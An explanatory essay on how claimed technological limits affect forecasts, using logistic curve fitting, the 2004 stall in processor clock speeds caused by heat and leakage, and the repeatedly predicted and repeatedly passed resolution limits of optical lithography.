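# Technological limits and forecasts: can a ceiling stop an advance from arriving on schedule?

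## What technological limits are and how progress is forecast

Technology forecasting tries to predict what a machine, material or technique will be able to do, and when. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) sorts the methods into four families: expert judgement, extrapolation of past trends, models, and scenarios or simulations. Extrapolation is the most vulnerable to limits. A forecaster extends the trend of a measure that has risen steadily and reads off the date when it reaches a chosen level. This assumes that the forces behind the past rise will continue, and the Council warns that extrapolation becomes harder to trust when those forces change.

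A limit, or ceiling, is a level that a measure of performance cannot pass, or could pass only at a cost nobody will pay. To see when a limit matters, suppose that a data link carries 1 gigabit per second today, that its speed doubles every two years, and that a holographic telephone call needs a speed L of 900 gigabits per second. The trend reaches L at a date T, a little under twenty years from now. Suppose also that an engineer claims links of this kind can never exceed some speed C.

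If C is 500, the engineer has refuted the forecast, at least for holographic calls over this kind of link. If C is 1,000, the calls are possible, but growth will probably slow as the links near their ceiling, delaying the calls past T. If C is a million, the engineer may be right about the ceiling, but the forecast still stands. So a ceiling can prevent an advance if it lies below L, or delay it if it slows growth before L. Otherwise it doesn't affect the date. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander objects to people who don't compare the ceiling with the level needed. They respond to a rising graph by saying that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shape, which is true, and then conclude that the graph will never reach the level under discussion, which doesn't follow.

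### Kinds of limit

Claimed limits rest on very different grounds:

- A law of physics can cap every possible machine. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, argue that the accelerating expansion of the universe leaves any civilisation a finite amount of energy to compute with. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, therefore cannot run for more than 600 years.
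- An engineering limit caps one design and leaves others open. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient chips of today's standard type (CMOS) can become, and leave out chips that would recover the energy of each switching operation.
- Cost can stop what physics allows. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that design costs had grown prohibitive for chips with small markets.
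- Law or public consent can do the same: a motorway speed limit governs how fast traffic moves, whatever the cars could manage.
- The supply of an input can run short. American data centres used 2.2% of the country's electricity in 2011, and because power stations take time to build, Markov judged that their consumption could not keep doubling every year. An input limit like this slows a trend without capping what is possible.
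- The measuring instrument can run out. An examination marked out of 100 registers no improvement beyond 100, though the pupils may still be learning.

How useful a limit is to a forecaster depends on what the limit is based on. Physical limits are firm, but they tend to be very far off. Markov compared two physical bounds on Moore's law, of 150 and 600 years, with the chip industry's own roadmap, which at the time gave it 10 to 20 years. He calls the physical bounds too loose to obstruct any practical computer. Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that nothing guarantees engineers will get as far as physics permits. A forecaster can therefore use a physical bound to estimate the most progress possible, but not how much of it engineers will achieve.

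Engineering limits, by contrast, are close enough to matter, but designers can often get round them. In the early 2000s the industry projected that leakage, the current that seeps through transistors even when they are idle, would become the main use of power in processors by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues report that this did not happen, and that leakage was below 2% of a processor's energy use in one 2014 measurement. The problem was real, but the industry changed the design, and in the 2010s manufacturers also moved to a fin-shaped transistor that leaks orders of magnitude less.

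A limit is binding for an advance if it halts progress before the technology reaches the level the advance needs. The same limit can therefore be binding for one advance and irrelevant to another that needs a lower level.

### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. The doubling time is then constant. If the quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every d years, its level after t years is

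y = y₀ × 2^(t/d).

A doubling time of two years means growth of about 40% a year. Costs can also fall by a steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015) found in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, a rate that halves the price every six to seven years.

The usual way to add a ceiling is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

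y = C / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))).

Here C is the ceiling, k sets the speed of early growth (the early doubling time is 0.693/k), and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve climbs fastest and the level is half of C. The formula assumes that the relative growth rate of the quantity y is k(1 − y/C), which falls as y approaches C. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is 1% below k, too small a difference to notice, but by half the ceiling it has fallen to half of k.

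Limits are hard to forecast mainly because that early brake is weak. The table compares the invented data link's progress along two logistic curves, whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten, with an exponential.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 8 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 12 | 60.2 | 63.6 | 64 |
| 16 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
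| 20 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |
| 28 | 943 | 6,210 | 16,384 |

After eight years and four doublings, the two curves are about 1% apart, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology. A forecaster in year 8 knows the growth rate well but almost nothing about the ceiling. The gap becomes plain only around year 16, when the lower curve is a fifth of the way to its limit.

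John D. Cook tried the exercise with simulated data in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*. He sampled 16 points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random error, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software found no answer, which is not very surprising, because the error at the very start of the curve was several times larger than the signal. But it also failed when the data ran right up to the inflection point. It succeeded only when the data ran well past that point, and even then the estimates ranged from about 0.83 to 1.70 over 1,000 trials. When the data ran further still, the range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18.

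Cook made the task much easier for the software by specifying that the curve was logistic. Real limits may not slow growth so gradually. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-shaped curves that grow at full exponential speed until they are halfway to the ceiling and then begin to slow. Below the halfway mark, no one could tell a low ceiling from a high one, even with an infinite number of perfect measurements, because the curves are identical there.

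Curve-fitting software will often return a ceiling anyway, and Sandberg and colleagues find that the fits tend to mistakenly place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. (On a logistic curve these are the same mistake, since the level at the inflection point is half the ceiling.) They give the example of "peak oil" forecasts. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak ever since, not always from fitted curves, while production rose. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound on the true one, unless there is reason to think that growth began to slow early. The 2026 dispute over the length of tasks that AI systems can complete also involves fits of this kind.

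Ceilings can still be known in advance, but only from evidence other than the early part of the curve. For example, we know on the first day of an epidemic that it cannot infect more people than there are. In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, Stuart Armstrong suggests handling such cases by drawing the plain exponential first, then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it.

### The distance to a limit

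For a quantity that grows exponentially, the natural unit of distance is the doubling. The number of doublings between the current level and a ceiling is

log₂(C / current level),

and multiplying by the doubling time turns it into years. The invented link stands at 1 gigabit per second. A ceiling of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings away, or about 27 years at two years per doubling. A ceiling of 1,000 is 10 doublings away, or 20 years. So a tenfold error about the ceiling moves the date by less than seven years, whereas an error about the doubling time carries through in full: if the speed really doubles every three years, 27 years become 40.

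This arithmetic assumes full speed all the way, which is safe only when L lies well below C. If growth is logistic and started far below the ceiling, the lag behind the plain exponential is

−log₂(1 − L/C)

doubling times. An advance that needs half of the ceiling comes one doubling time late. One that needs 90% comes 3.3 doubling times late, and at 99% the figure is 6.6. Holographic calls at 900 gigabits per second would thus arrive about three months behind schedule under a ceiling of 10,000, and more than six and a half years behind under a ceiling of 1,000. A sudden brake would give a shorter delay, and one that began early a longer one.

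Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that one arithmetic operation could use on a CMOS chip. They added the energy to switch somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistors to the energy to charge the wires that join them. Since nobody knows the exact minimum for any of these quantities, they repeatedly drew values at random from plausible ranges and looked at the spread of the results. Their central estimate allows a 207-fold improvement in energy efficiency, or 7.7 doublings, over the H100, a leading Nvidia chip for data centres at the time. Efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace it would reach the limit about 21 years after 2023. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction (one standard deviation), which is 2.3 doublings, or some six years each way. Whether the industry will still be using this design by then is a larger uncertainty.

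The same conversion gives Krauss and Starkman's bound of 600 years. They calculate that no observer can process more than about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Reaching that total from a single bit takes 399 doublings, or just under 600 years at 18 months each. If the true ceiling were a thousand times higher, the bound would increase by only 15 years.

### Base rates and hindcasts

Measuring the distance to a claimed limit in doublings helps only if the limit is real, and claims of limits have a mixed record. One way to judge a new claim is by the base rate, which is how often claimed limits took hold in comparable past cases. If engineers had announced 40 limits in comparable technologies, and 12 had taken hold by the date in question, the base rate would be 30%, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about the forty-first should start there. Comparable cases are hard to choose, however. A set of famous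 failed predictions will give a very different rate from a set of abandoned technologies, and neither is a fair sample.

A hindcast provides such evidence without relying on memory. The forecaster picks a past year, makes a forecast from the data available up to then, and checks it against what followed. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies and used the size of the past errors to put probabilities on new forecasts. For example, based on the other technologies, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

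Their method does not include a ceiling. It treats a break in a trend only as one more forecasting error, which slightly widens the range of later forecasts. They also measured only cost, because it is comparable across technologies, but cost can keep falling after performance has stalled. A base rate of this kind therefore leaves out any specific, well-founded claim that some measure of performance cannot pass C, and a forecaster has to weigh that claim separately.

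## Processor clock speed: a heat limit that stopped the trend

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed, or frequency, is the number of steps it takes per second. At 1 gigahertz (GHz), it takes a billion. According to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, Intel raised the frequency of its PC chips from 5 megahertz in 1979 to more than 750 times that in 2004. This is one doubling every 2.6 years. The rise then almost stopped, at a limit whose physical cause engineers had described in 1974.

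### The forecasts and the chips that followed

In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), a talk to a conference of chip designers, Patrick Gelsinger of Intel predicted that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. Clock speed had been doubling about every two years. Intel was selling a 1.5 GHz chip at the end of 2000, so the trend would have led to more than 30 GHz in 2010, which is above his forecast. But he also warned that if all the trends continued, chips would soon draw too much power for any practical use.

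Others in the industry expected much the same. Chip makers published a joint roadmap, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set out what each coming generation of chips would need. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) lists the roadmap's projected clock frequencies as 4.0 GHz for 2004, 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. In February 2003, Intel was still promising 10 GHz or more by the end of the decade, according to *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* (LaPedus, 2003).

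Chip speeds kept pace with the roadmap's projections through 2004. In 2001 manufacturers were reaching 2.1 GHz, Design & Reuse reported, which matched the 1999 edition's projection for that year. By the end of 2004 Intel was selling a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4, within 5% of the 2001 edition's figure. In 2010, however, Intel's six-core Core i7-980X ran at 3.33 GHz, less than a third of the projected speed. Twenty more years of the old trend would have taken frequency to almost 800 GHz, but in 2024 Intel's Core i9-14900KS could reach 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts.

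### How shrinking kept chips cool

A chip computes by charging and emptying tiny capacitances, which are the gates of its transistors and the wires between them. Each charge takes energy in proportion to C V², where C is now the capacitance (not a ceiling) and V is the supply voltage. If the chip does this f times a second, its switching power is proportional to

C V² f.

The power ends up as heat, which has to leave through the chip's surface, so the heat limit applies to power per unit of area.

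Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor without raising that quantity. They divided all its dimensions and voltages by the same factor, k. The capacitance then falls by k, and because the smaller transistor switches k times faster, the frequency can rise by k. The power of each transistor changes by a factor of

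(1/k) × (1/k)² × k = 1/k².

Each transistor also takes up only 1/k² of the area, so power per unit of area stays the same. Dennard and his colleagues made transistors at a fifth of the usual size and found that the currents and voltages were also about a fifth as large. They concluded that the cooling problem would be "essentially unchanged" even if a designer put many more circuits on a chip. Engineers call this way of shrinking transistors Dennard scaling.

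A new generation of chips typically has a k of about 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors per unit of area. The table shows one such generation under Dennard's rules, then with voltage fixed, and then with both voltage and frequency fixed. Each entry is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

| | Dennard's rules | Voltage stuck | Voltage and frequency stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
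| Voltage, V | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency, f | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor, C V² f | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

Once the voltage stops falling, power per unit of area nearly doubles with each generation, rising by a factor of k². After three generations it is 7.5 times as high. Keeping the frequency constant doesn't fully solve the problem, because the number of transistors grows faster than the capacitance of each one falls.

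Chips were also already hot when voltage stopped falling, because designers had raised clock frequency faster than Dennard's rules called for. The rules implied a rise of about 1.4-fold per generation, but Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, found that Intel had doubled frequency each time, largely by doing less work in each clock cycle. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, report that power per unit of area rose 30-fold even though the industry roughly followed Dennard's rules for voltage.

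### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a certain level. To keep it fast on a lower supply voltage, designers have to lower this turn-on voltage too. But the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor grows exponentially as the turn-on voltage falls. In Borkar's 1999 estimates, each 100-millivolt reduction makes a chip at 100°C leak ten times as much.

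That rate depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor does not improve it. Dennard and colleagues had pointed out this exception to their scaling rules. They considered cooling the transistors in proportion to their size, but this would have disrupted the other scaling relationships, and they concluded that designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept the leak.

For a long time leakage was too small to matter. Borkar calculated that if designers lowered the turn-on voltage by 15% per generation, leakage power would grow about fivefold each time, while switching power stayed constant. At that rate, leakage that started at 1% of switching power would exceed it within three generations. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Continuing Moore's Law*, Borkar (2003) said that in practice, lowering the voltage further makes no sense once leakage makes up half of a chip's power.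 Supply voltage had fallen in step with transistor size since the mid-1990s. Horowitz and colleagues date the end of that trend to the 130-nanometre generation, which Intel was shipping in early 2003. By then the supply voltage had reached a little over 1 volt, and afterwards it fell slowly, if at all.

The transistors themselves could have gone faster. According to AnandTech, the fastest ones in laboratories switched at 100 GHz or more in 2005, and one small adding circuit inside the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 ran at 7.6 GHz. But designers couldn't run a whole chip at such speeds and remove the heat at a price PC buyers would pay.

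### From faster cores to more cores

Intel hit the heat limit with Prescott, the 2004 version of the Pentium 4. AnandTech reports that Intel had expected the design to reach 5 GHz and its successors to come close to 10 GHz. After numerous revisions, Prescott reached 3.8 GHz. At that speed it gave off up to 115 watts of heat, and leakage accounted for somewhere between 35% and 50% of that heat.

In May 2004, Intel dropped Prescott's successor, Tejas, and a related server chip (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* adds that the company brought forward its dual-core chips, which have two complete processors on one piece of silicon, by 12 to 18 months. An Intel spokesman denied in IT World Canada that engineering difficulties were behind the decision. That is hard to reconcile with Intel's admission, reported in the New York Times'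 *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), that it had hit a "thermal wall". In October, Intel also cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4. A spokesman said in InternetNews' *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans* that Intel could make such a chip but would need more resources to do so in high volume. Heat therefore limited clock speed by making faster chips too expensive to mass-produce.

Two cores can do more work than one for the same power because a slower core can also run at a lower voltage, and power is proportional to frequency times the square of the voltage. Naffziger, an engineer at Intel's rival AMD, gives an example in the presentation *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*. If a core's voltage and frequency are reduced by 15% and a second identical core is added, the pair does about 1.7 times the work of the original core, for what Naffziger says is the same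 power. This is slightly generous, since the formula gives 2 × 0.85³, or 1.23 times the power. With a 21% reduction, the power would be equal and the pair would do 1.6 times the work.

The alternative was to use the extra transistors to build one larger core. Borkar cites Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a core's performance grows only with the square root of its complexity. Doubling the logic in a single core would therefore add about 40% to performance, whereas he expected two smaller cores to add 70% to 80%. AnandTech objected that this comparison made the two smaller cores look too good, because the 40% gain came in almost every program without any effort by programmers, while the 70% to 80% gain came easily in only a few.

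Single-core performance kept improving, but more slowly. On a standard test of integer arithmetic, AnandTech gives scores of 560 for the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 of 2000, 1,167 for the 3.06 GHz version of November 2002 and 1,666 for the 3.8 GHz version on sale in early 2005. Growth thus fell from about 44% a year to about 15%. The remaining gains were possible because designers could still get more work out of each clock cycle with larger on-chip memories and better software. Total capacity grew much faster. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* describes a pattern in which each generation doubled the number of cores at a steady frequency, which doubled the peak amount of work a chip could do, provided that software kept all the cores busy.

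### Amdahl's law

That proviso is the price of the substitute. Most programs contain some steps that have to wait for the result of an earlier step, and extra cores can't help with those. If a fraction s of a program's running time is serial in this way, and the rest divides perfectly among n cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

This is Amdahl's law. Naffziger takes 10% as a typical serial share. Eight cores then give a speedup of 4.7, 41% less than the ideal of 8. A thousand cores give 9.9, and the speedup can't exceed 10 however many cores are added. The extra cores also have to fetch their data from outside the chip, and Naffziger estimates that the power this takes would reduce performance by about another 10%.

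Adding cores therefore has its own limit, since a program whose serial fraction is s can run at most 1/s times faster. A program with 10% serial code needs nine cores to run five times faster, and no number of cores will make it run twelve times faster unless someone rewrites it. Some users were worse off at first, because a program that is more than 70% serial runs more slowly on Naffziger's pair of slowed cores than on the single core they replaced. Owners of large servers had little reason to complain, since a database that handles thousands of separate requests is easy to divide among cores.

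### Who saw the limit coming

Engineers had known the cause for thirty years, and some also predicted the date correctly. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a review of the technical literature, cites a 1995 paper in which Davari, Dennard and Shahidi explained why the turn-on voltage could not keep shrinking. They expected leakage to remain a fairly minor problem until 2004, the year of Intel's cancellations. Also in 1995, Jan Rabaey wrote in a textbook that power was becoming the dominant concern in chip design and that no new technology seemed likely to relieve it soon.

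In 1999, Borkar calculated that if the trends continued, a processor would draw about 2,000 watts in 2010, or about 10,000 if the supply voltage stopped falling. He thought 100 to 200 watts was realistic. Borkar ran Intel's circuit research, so the company that promised 10 GHz had his calculation.

The review found it hard to tell from the roadmaps whether the people who wrote them had grasped the implications, but the documents do suggest some reasons why the published forecasts still assumed the old rate of growth. One is that a cautious forecast had recently turned out far too low. In 1989 Intel had forecast a processor of more than 250 MHz for 2000, and by the end of 2000 it was selling one six times as fast. Gelsinger recalled this error in the talk in which he forecast 20 to 30 GHz.

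The industry had also overcome a heat crisis before. Horowitz and colleagues write that in the 1980s chips had grown so hot that manufacturers switched to a different kind of circuit, CMOS, which cut a processor's power use to roughly a tenth. People who remembered that switch could reasonably hope for a similar solution, but Rabaey had noted that this time nobody could name the technology that would provide it.

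Engineers were developing remedies, the most prominent of which in 2003 were "sleep transistors", which cut off the current to idle parts of a chip. LaPedus reports that Intel expected them to reduce leakage by a factor of ten to a hundred. But in the same article Borkar put the saving in total power at only 10% to 20%, when even his milder projection for 2010 put power at least ten times too high. Anyone could have made that comparison without inside knowledge, and it was much better evidence about whether chips would reach 10 GHz than the smoothness of the past trend.

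The roadmap lowered its projected growth rate only gradually. In 2006 it still projected clock speeds of 20 GHz for 2012. From 2007 it projected growth of about 8% a year, which also proved too fast.

### What stopped and what continued

Gelsinger's forecast for clock frequency was at least six times too high, but his forecast for transistor count was right. The Core i7-980X, released in 2010, had about 1.17 billion transistors. Processors also kept becoming more energy efficient at the pace that Ho and colleagues measured. A forecast for 2010 based on frequency therefore failed, but one based on total computation could still succeed if the work divided well among cores.

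The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because the added transistors would eventually have melted the chip. Yet transistor counts kept doubling after voltage stopped falling, because designers stopped raising the frequency and added transistors that are idle most of the time. They often chose memory, since only a small part of it is active at any moment. Borkar estimated that memory uses about a tenth as much power per unit of area as logic.

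To keep shrinking transistors, engineers also had to reduce another leak, through the insulating layer under each transistor's gate, which had become only a few atoms thick. They did solve this problem. They had been working since the mid-1990s on materials that could insulate as well in a thicker layer, and Intel began selling chips with one in 2007. The literature review concludes that the problem was very easy to foresee, but that only years of tinkering could show which remedy would work.

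## Optical lithography: a limit predicted many times and passed

Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds stalled because chip makers kept finding ways to print finer patterns with light, a process called optical lithography. Since the late 1970s, experts have repeatedly calculated the finest pattern that light could print, and manufacturers have then printed finer ones. Of the technologies expected to replace optical lithography, X-ray lithography never took over mass production, and extreme ultraviolet lithography entered it more than a decade late.

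### How finely light can print

A chip maker coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern of one layer of the circuit, and projects the image onto the resist. A developing chemical then washes away the exposed parts, leaving a stencil for the next step, such as etching. The chip maker repeats this for every layer, and each layer has to line up with the ones beneath it.

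The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure is

R = k1 × wavelength / NA.

R, the resolution, is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest set of parallel lines that the machine can print, so a smaller R is better. The other terms are:

- The wavelength is that of the light source, in nanometres (nm).
- NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. It cannot exceed the refractive index of whatever lies between lens and wafer, which is 1 for air and 1.44 for water at a wavelength of 193 nm.
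- k1 covers everything else that affects the image, such as the resist, the design of the mask and the angle of the illumination. Diffraction, the spreading of light waves, keeps it from falling below 0.25 in a single exposure.

The table applies the formula to three machines. The values for the oldest come from Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), the most detailed study of why the early predictions failed. The other two rows use the minimum value of k1.

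| Machine | Wavelength | k1 | NA | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s, mercury lamp | 436 nm | 1.0 | 0.167 | 2,611 nm |
| 193 nm laser, water under the lens | 193 nm | 0.25 | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 nm | 0.25 | 0.33 | 10 nm |

Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the laser's, but R falls only 3.5-fold because the NA is much smaller. Newer extreme ultraviolet machines have an NA of 0.55, which lowers R to about 6 nm.

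The formula limits how closely lines can be packed. Brueck (2004) points out in *Optical litho* that it doesn't limit how thin a single line can be, because a chip maker can overexpose the resist or thin it afterwards. Reports of lines much narrower than R are therefore not evidence that anyone has exceeded the formula's limit.

### The predicted end points

Henderson dates the first confident prediction to 1977. Experts believed machines could hardly use wavelengths below about 240 nm. (Henderson calls this the "i-line", but the i-line of a mercury lamp is at 365 nm.) With the other two terms unchanged, the limit was 240/0.167, or about 1,440 nm. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, and the industry expected one of them to take over before the end of the 1980s.

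Gordon Moore of Intel, after whom Moore's law is named, made several such predictions. In a 2003 talk, *No Exponential is Forever*, he recalled thinking that chip makers would never get below 1,000 nm (one micron), a couple of wavelengths of visible light, and later that ultraviolet light might take them to 250 nm at best. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) told a conference of lithographers that he saw no way for conventional optics to get below 180 nm. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought that this time the materials posed a fundamental problem. By the late 1990s, in the Semiconductor Digest interview *Moore's Law extended*, he accepted that his engineers could reach 130 nm and put the barrier at 100 nm.

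In April 2001, Intel's *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* predicted that the existing technology would reach its physical limits in a few years. Electronics Online's *Ultraviolet Chip Making* (2001) put the limit at 100 nm. Rothschild's *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* quotes an expert who wrote in 2002 that optics would not reach the 45 nm generation "without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced". The expert deserves some credit, because such an invention did arrive.

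| Date | Forecaster | Predicted limit | Reasoning | Reached later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–80 | Industry experts | 1,440 nm | Lenses could not grow; light below 240 nm impractical | 500 nm by about 1990 |
| About 1978 | Moore and others | 1,000 nm | About two wavelengths of visible light | 250 nm by 1997 |
| 1994 | Industry experts | 200 nm, within three to four years | Wavelength of light | 90 nm by 2003 |
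| 1995 | Moore | 180 nm | Materials, depth of focus | 90 nm by 2003 |
| Late 1990s | Moore | 100 nm | Lenses opaque below 193 nm | 45 nm by 2010 |
| 2001 | Intel and partners | 100 nm | "Physical limits" | 45 nm by 2010 |
| 2002 | Expert quoted by Rothschild | 45 nm | No known way to get there | 45 nm by 2010 |

Brueck remarks that the end of optics always seemed to be at most two generations of chips away. According to SPIE's *FAB Expectations*, lithographers had a joke law that the end was always seven years away.

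### Henderson's explanation

Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on every commercial product development project between 1962 and 1986. She found that the "natural" limit of 1977 combined a law of physics with several unquestioned assumptions about equipment and customers.

The most important one concerned the lens. The dominant machine of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and its NA could hardly be raised above 0.167. Experts also had a more general argument against larger apertures, which was that they reduce the depth of focus, the margin within which the wafer may sit too high or too low before the image blurs:

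depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA².

Dividing the depth of focus by R, with k1 equal to 1, gives 0.5/NA, which doesn't depend on the wavelength. Chip makers wanted a depth of focus at least three times R, which requires an NA of no more than 0.5/3, or 0.167. With NA limited to that value, a shorter wavelength seemed to be the only way to reduce R further.

Each part of this argument eventually failed. Machines that used glass lenses, which can have a larger aperture, came on the market in 1978. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made a series of advances in lens-making, which experts had regarded as a mature science. Their Western rivals took years to catch up. Chip makers also learned to position wafers more precisely. By the early 1990s the best of them could work with a depth of focus only about equal to R, which by the same arithmetic allows an NA of 0.5.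 Better resists, masks and process control lowered k1 from 1.0 to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design had led engineers to mistake its current performance for an absolute limit. She adds that if X-ray lithography had arrived on time, historians could have explained the change by the physics of wavelengths, and nobody would have noticed the engineers' assumptions. Belief in a limit can also be self-fulfilling if companies stop paying for better lenses and put the money into the successor.

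Her case is persuasive about 1977, but she goes too far in concluding that limits derived from a technology's own logic are likely to be fundamentally misleading. In 2004 Brueck multiplied a k1 of 0.25 by the 193 nm wavelength, divided by 1.3, the aperture he thought water would allow, and got 37 nm. Rothschild reports that the best machines of 2010 resolved 38 nm. The calculation succeeded because Brueck used the lowest k1 that diffraction permits and an aperture close to the highest that water permits, whereas the experts of 1977 had used the values of their own machines.

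### Which terms changed

By 2010 all three terms had moved a long way from where they stood in the late 1970s.

| Term | Late 1970s | 2010 | Improvement | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 436 nm | 193 nm | 2.3-fold | Lasers in place of mercury lamps |
| NA | 0.167 | 1.35 | 8.1-fold | Larger glass lenses, then water under the lens |
| k1 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 3.7-fold | Better resists, masks and illumination |
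| R | 2,611 nm | 39 nm | 68-fold | |

R halved six times in succession. Changes in aperture accounted for about half of those halvings, and changes in wavelength, which the forecasters had treated as the real barrier, contributed least.

Moore was right that suitable lens materials run out below 193 nm. From 1997 to 2003 the industry's preferred next step was a 157 nm laser, which needed large lenses of almost perfect calcium fluoride crystal. Rothschild attributes its abandonment to problems with materials and the cost of growing the crystals. The 157 nm laser also offered only a small advantage. In air, with an NA of 0.9, its best possible resolution was 0.25 × 157/0.9, or 44 nm. A 193 nm machine with water between lens and wafer could beat that while keeping its existing laser. Engineers had considered this technique, called immersion lithography, impractical until a few years before they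 adopted it.

Some attempts to get past the limit failed, and an approach that had worked could fail when taken further. After water had worked so well, researchers looked for liquids with a higher refractive index. The best transparent ones had an index of about 1.65, which would have raised the numerical aperture by only 15%, and by the end of 2008 the effort no longer looked worth the money.

### Printing the same layer twice

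With water under the lens and k1 at 0.27, there was almost nothing left to gain from the formula. But the formula applies to a single exposure, and chip makers can use several. In double patterning, they split a dense layer between two masks, each with lines far enough apart to print, and place the second set of lines in the gaps of the first. The finished pattern has half the spacing of either exposure. This effectively lowers the k1 floor from 0.25 to 0.125, which gives an R of 18 nm with the same machine.

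One version needs only one exposure. The chip maker prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. Rothschild reports an effective k1 of 0.15 from this method.

Brueck estimated that double patterning would cost two to three times as much as a single exposure. Any misalignment between the two exposures also makes the lines uneven, and Brueck thought the alignment would have to be accurate to about 1 nm. For these reasons Rothschild considered it risky to assume that further rounds of patterning would take chips below 23 nm. Yet in 2016 Flagello wrote in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that factories were printing features a twentieth of the wavelength in size, or about 10 nm. Flagello worked for Nikon, which sold the machines, but he was describing existing mass production. "Nobody predicted this," he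 added, though Pease (2005) had come close, saying in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* that optics could be stretched to 10 nm features.

### The successors that came late

Companies began investing in X-ray lithography before 1970, and Henderson reports that IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on it by 1994. In 1982 a trade magazine called X-rays "Optical's Heir". The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1,000 to 1,500 nm, but optical machines soon printed those too. By 1994 an X-ray machine had to print features of about 100 nm to be worth buying.

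Each postponement of X-ray lithography made its mask harder to produce, because chip patterns had become finer. An optical machine shrinks the image of its mask, typically fivefold, so the mask can be fairly coarse, but an X-ray mask has to be the same size as the finished pattern. It also needs a layer thick enough to absorb X-rays, and at fine dimensions this leaves features much taller than they are wide, as Moore explained to Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore*, an interview from about 1997. Moore also said that some in the industry had lost their enthusiasm for X-rays. By 2005, at least 15 years after X-rays were supposed to have taken over, Pease was listing them among the technologies that had failed to displace optics. He concluded that a new technology has to be ten times better than the one it replaces.

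Extreme ultraviolet light used to go by the name of soft X-rays, until, Moore said, X-rays got a bad name. It did eventually reach the factory, but long after its announced dates:

- In March 2001, Intel expected manufacturing machines by 2005 and dominance in mass production before the end of the decade.
- Also in 2001, Anderson, in *Extreme ultraviolet lithography prototype unveiled*, reported that factories would have it by 2005.
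- A report in Energy Daily, from about 2003, gave 2007 as the industry's target for mass production.
- Flagello recalls that forecasters had assigned it to the 45 nm generation, which Rothschild describes as in production by 2010.

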